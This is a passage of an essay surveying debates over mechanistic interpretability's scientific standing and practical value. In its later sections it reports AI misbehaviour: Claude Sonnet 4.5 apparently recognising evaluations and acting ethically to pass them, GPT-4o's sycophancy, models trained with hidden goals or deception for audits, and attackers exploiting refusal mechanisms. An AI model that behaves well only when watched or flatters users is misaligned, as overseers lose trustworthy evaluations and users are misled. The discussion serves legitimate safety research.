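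They look for a "signal of structure" to tell a real observation from an imagined one. This is a pattern that is too detailed to be noise and can't have come from the measurement or anything else except the thing under study. One of their examples is the pattern of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. They think such a pattern is convincing even if the researcher picked it out from many uninteresting ones. Saliency maps don't qualify, since most of their visible structure may come from the input photograph.

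The hard part is ruling out other sources of a pattern, and closer inspection often can't do it. For feature labels, researchers needed a control with random weights. Qualitative work is good for discovering that something needs explaining, but a claim about the mechanism still needs an intervention or another test that could count against it.

### A mathematical theory of learning

A shared theory might instead come from the study of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that one is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, because it describes how training moves a network's weights, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. They offer five kinds of evidence:

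- Mathematicians can fully solve the training of some simplified networks, such as deep networks without non-linear steps.
- Training becomes easier to describe in extreme cases, for example as the layers become infinitely wide.
- Simple laws describe some overall quantities, such as how performance improves with scale.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings, which lets them tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one.
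- Different networks show some of the same behaviour and learn similar representations.

A theory of this kind could answer the complaint about prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of a model's size removes 5 per cent of its remaining avoidable error. After ten doublings, about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) of the original avoidable error would be left, and anyone with enough computing power could check that prediction.

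But these predictions mostly concern averages over a whole network. We couldn't use them to work out which attention heads GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence about Mary and John. Simon and colleagues accept that the two fields explain different things. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to support the other. If the comparison is fair, interpretability can be a science without physics-like laws, since biologists also explain many particular mechanisms without deriving them from a few equations. Learning mechanics is also unfinished, and its advocates admit that people still train networks mainly with methods found by trial and error.

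### Agreeing on how to test claims

Researchers may agree on tests before they agree on a theory. Barez and colleagues propose a framework that evaluates mechanistic claims on five dimensions in one protocol. They discuss its limitations, still count evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems, and describe the field's standards as evolving.

A common protocol would remove some confusion. Wang et al. and Shi et al. used different tests of whether the same GPT-2 circuit was minimal, and they reached opposite conclusions. If they had used the same test, we could compare their results. Researchers would still have to decide which test is right, and that depends partly on what the explanation is for.

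Olah and Jermyn's warning also applies here, because researchers who standardise a measure too early may improve their scores without learning more about networks. Researchers could check a protocol by using it to judge both correct and plausible but wrong explanations of networks whose algorithms are known, and counting how many of the wrong ones pass.

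## How useful is an incomplete explanation?

Nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model, so anyone using mechanistic interpretability today has to work with partial ones. Some critics think these are worth so little that the field should shrink. Researchers in the field disagree about whether to make the most of partial explanations or keep working towards complete ones.

### The complexity objection

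Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact and the whole behaves in ways that no single part does. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of single neurons. People can't fully explain even their own decisions. For example, drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next.

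Their second argument is that a short explanation will leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a much smaller model.

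The argument about size counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but researchers mostly explain one behaviour at a time. We can describe the induction head in a few sentences because it does one fairly simple thing. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because the faithfulness of the GPT-2 circuit for names varied widely even on the narrow set of sentences researchers used to test it.

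Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the returns from more than a decade of work are "roughly nonexistent". They cite saliency maps that barely changed when the network was randomised, neurons in BERT whose apparent meaning depended on the dataset, and the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders. In another example, DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

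This list is selective. Olah coined "mechanistic" partly to distance his work from saliency maps, so their failure is weak evidence about circuits. The list also leaves out explanations that have held up better, such as the Fourier account of modular addition. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and changes them to make a model more honest or harder to attack. Many researchers would call that mechanistic too, so the dispute is partly about which level of a network to study, and less about whether to look inside at all.

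### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, uses the comparison with biology to defend interpretability. Networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. Having been built by people helps less than it seems to, since nobody designed the networks' mechanisms, but researchers can repeat their experiments exactly.

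Other sceptics say that AI is a branch of engineering and needs results more than theories. Potts answers that this is like structural engineers saying they don't need models of wind. Some sceptics cite the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power keep beating methods built on human knowledge. Potts replies that interpretability needn't put human knowledge into a model. For instance, researchers who studied how transformers represent word order found more scalable ways to represent it, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

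He offers several counterexamples to the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved any models. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. But he also counts "free-form, ad hoc analyses" of networks as interpretability. That definition is so broad that almost any improvement that began with somebody studying a network counts as a success for the field, and we learn little about whether circuits or features were worth finding.

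Potts concedes the most on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature at any stage. Potts writes that he still has no safety success story for interpretability. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he says, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and fund interpretability as a long-term investment, for when those tests stop working.

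### Working on proxies

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up complete reverse engineering as its near-term aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) write that the team now starts from a real goal, called a North Star, and looks for a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. For example, if the goal is to detect a hidden aim in a future model, the proxy might be finding an aim that other researchers have planted in a current one.

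The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an imperfect one to count, or what reducing it further would make possible. They learned far more from tasks with a definite outcome. For example, they tested their prediction that autoencoder probes would work better on unfamiliar data and found it mostly false.

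Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. They accept that the result often isn't mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, and think the name doesn't matter. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". The team is more cautious in its post, where it concedes that ambitious work might succeed with more time and doesn't ask everyone to stop.

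One reader replied that important discoveries mostly come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The post allows for exploration, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result. That seems reasonable for a project of a few months, but less suitable for developing a theory of what a feature is, which might not help with any measurable task for years.

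### What a partial search can't rule out

Defenders of the ambitious programme think partial understanding is not enough for the most important task for safety, which is showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Researchers can find such a mechanism by explaining part of a model, but to rule one out they would have to explain the whole model.

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. We can work out how reassuring that should be. Suppose we thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance of such a mechanism, that it would be equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would recognise it on sight. The chance that it exists but escaped the search is then

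(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07

so the risk has fallen only from 10 to about 7 per cent. If the team had covered 90 per cent of the model, it would have fallen to about 1 per cent. Both figures are optimistic, since teams may not recognise what they see, and nobody knows how to measure coverage properly. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report what they examined and to write that they found no deception circuit there, instead of writing that none exists.

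In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. He expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point. He argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

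Gao argues that ambitious work can be measured too. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows, so researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them as the methods improve. He cites progress since the GPT-2 circuit for names, which has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. His team's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their circuits also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which everything outside the circuit is set to its average over all the training text, not just over similar sentences. But his team trained those models to be simple, and he is only guessing that the approach will extend to existing models.

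A commenter on the post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. To answer one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to understand the whole model, because something elsewhere in it could change the answer. Even rough arguments are difficult because of self-repair and attention heads that lower the right answer's score, and a programme that settles for rough arguments is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue, because it may be more likely to apply to very different systems.

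### Judging research by the decisions it changes

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), whose 12 authors include Saphra and Wiegreffe, proposes a common standard for judging usefulness. It calls work actionable if the work produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that somebody "would not have" made without the insight. The paper rates work on concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies the action, and validation, meaning how much evidence there is that the action helps.

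| Concreteness | Validation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The GPT-2 circuit for names, which gave later researchers something to build on |
| High | Low | Proposed ways of checking scientific models so that people can trust their predictions |
| High | High | Methods that edit facts in a model's MLP layers |

They blame the shortage of work in the last row on three kinds of barrier. Journals and conferences accept new methods that have no application, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, and never compare their method with an ordinary alternative. Finally, the tools are hard for outsiders to use, and most need a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least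 one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

Orgad and colleagues then name five domains where they think knowing why a model does something gives researchers an advantage:

- Failures that persist as models grow, such as hallucination and bias. Ordinary tests detect these without explaining them.
- Alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what people intend. They doubt that tests of behaviour alone can rule out a hidden backdoor.
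- Surgical interventions, which repair one fault without the cost and side effects of retraining. They admit these aren't fully practical yet.
- The design of new models, which now proceeds largely by trial and error.
- Translating explanations into useful concepts. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a list of influential pixels doesn't answer that.

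For most of the five, the paper argues that interpretability should help but doesn't yet show that it does. Some of the successes it cites elsewhere also come from outside mechanistic work. In one, researchers used influence functions to identify which demonstrations did harm, then trained robots to state-of-the-art results with only 33 per cent of the original data. Influence functions trace behaviour back to training examples but don't describe the computation in between.

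The most useful part of the proposal is probably its rule about comparisons. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers grade "on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They want every method that changes a model's output to be tested against prompting and fine-tuning, and to leave the model's other abilities intact. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that looking inside a model has disadvantages that the simpler methods avoid, so these tests will favor whatever research scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. In response to similar worries, Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work is still necessary and that not every study has to be actionable immediately.

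Orgad and colleagues also claim that a successful application is evidence that an insight reflects how the model really works. Fact editing, which they count among the validated successes, shows the limits of this claim. ROME's edits succeed, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it, so the edits worked even though the reasoning behind them was unsound. Orgad and colleagues do list faithfulness as a separate criterion, and this case suggests that researchers need to test it separately.

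### Has looking inside helped?

The best-known practical use of an incomplete explanation came a month after Potts published his essay. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0 per cent. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

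In this case, the simple method of counting bad behaviour in a test gave a misleading answer. Intervening on the model's activations exposed the problem, even though no one had explained how the model recognises a test. Developers could instead try to write tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it gets harder as models improve.

But the 8 per cent isn't a reliable estimate of how the model behaves outside tests. The intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. The intervention might also have made the model behave worse for some unrelated reason, so the true rate could instead be lower. Joshi and colleagues warn that successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction. This may not have mattered much for Anthropic's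 immediate purpose, since a large change was reason enough to distrust the score of 0.

Auditing exercises offer a more direct comparison of techniques. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. The teams used different techniques, but a team's success also depends on its skill, so a convincing comparison needs several teams with each kind of access to the model. Barez and colleagues describe the exercise as a proxy for finding a goal that arose by itself, but a planted goal may leave clearer traces.

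Researchers can run many more trials if language models do the auditing. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) gave auditing agents an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues report that tools of this kind did not clearly help the agents. An agent that only writes prompts and studies the replies may therefore do about as well, at least with current tools.

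The evidence on changing models is also mixed. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that uses autoencoder features to find and edit the weights associated with a dangerous subject. It cut accuracy on the subject to near chance and did less damage to other knowledge than the methods its designers compared it with. But developers can also keep the subject out of the training data. In one study, language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on data from which material on biological threats had been filtered out, were still resistant to learning that material after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. Filtering is expensive and has to happen before training, so editing is more clearly useful for models that already exist.

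Prompting often controls a model's behavior better than steering directions do, and it takes almost no effort. Steering directions found on one set of examples also tend to be less effective on related tasks, and they can stop working without producing an error message.

### Does success on a proxy carry over?

Joshi and colleagues think the pragmatic approach assumes what it is meant to avoid. Suppose a probe detects deception in models trained to deceive. It may have learned to recognise deception, or only some trace of that particular training. Both explanations predict success on the proxy, but the probe will catch a model that became deceptive without such training only if the first is true. Success on a proxy therefore carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations that predict success on the proxy but failure at the goal. They treat this as a question of identifiability,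 and cite the failure of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data as an example of what happens when researchers ignore it.

The pragmatist can answer that the proxy approach already includes a test for this. Nanda and colleagues tell researchers to ask whether success on a proxy would really make them believe they had got closer to the North Star, and to choose another proxy if it wouldn't. We can write the test as

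new odds = old odds × *P*(success | deception) ÷ *P*(success | training trace)

where the two probabilities are the chances of success if the probe detects deception and if it detects a training trace. With invented numbers, suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. On the first proxy, both give the probe a 90 per cent chance of success, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and a success teaches us nothing. Now suppose other researchers plant deception by a quite different kind of training. The first explanation still predicts success with a probability of 90 per cent, but the second gives it only 30. If the probe succeeds, the odds rise to 3 to 1.

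Put this way, the two sides want nearly the same thing, since a result on a proxy task can change a careful researcher's mind only if it counts against a rival explanation. Pragmatists can also point out that researchers discovered the weakness of autoencoder probes by testing them on proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues would say that a theory of identifiability lets researchers predict such failures.

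Their objection still applies when nobody has thought of the right rival explanation. Someone who has never considered the training trace will be impressed by the first proxy and see no need for a second. Writing down the rival explanations beforehand is a precaution that takes little effort, and it doesn't require proving that only one explanation fits. Some rivals also can't be tested with any current proxy. For example, nobody can test a probe today on a future model that has learned to represent its reasoning in ways that probes can't detect.

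### Does understanding models make them safer?

In a survey of how useful incomplete explanations are, Barez and colleagues conclude that many earlier studies assumed that understanding leads directly to safer systems, an assumption they call "largely untested". They credit the field with real progress in extracting features, finding circuits and changing behaviour, but say that its usefulness for safety is still disputed. They recommend using interpretability as one layer of defence alongside behavioural tests and safety training.

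They are cautious partly because partial understanding can do harm. A developer might release a model because an analysis of some of its circuits found nothing wrong. Attackers could study a published account of how a model refuses requests and write prompts that avoid the mechanism. Interpretability also competes for money with other safety work, and Barez and colleagues want anyone planning a large investment in it to estimate first how much the same money would improve safety if spent elsewhere.

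Elsewhere in the survey they write that mechanistic analysis will probably remain indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. They cite work in which researchers detected deliberately hidden behaviour from a model's activations after standard tests had failed to reveal it. The case of Sonnet 4.5 offers similar evidence. But "indispensable" is a strong word for methods whose overall effect on safety is largely untested. Both examples support the narrower claim that looking inside a model can sometimes reveal a problem that its answers don't show.
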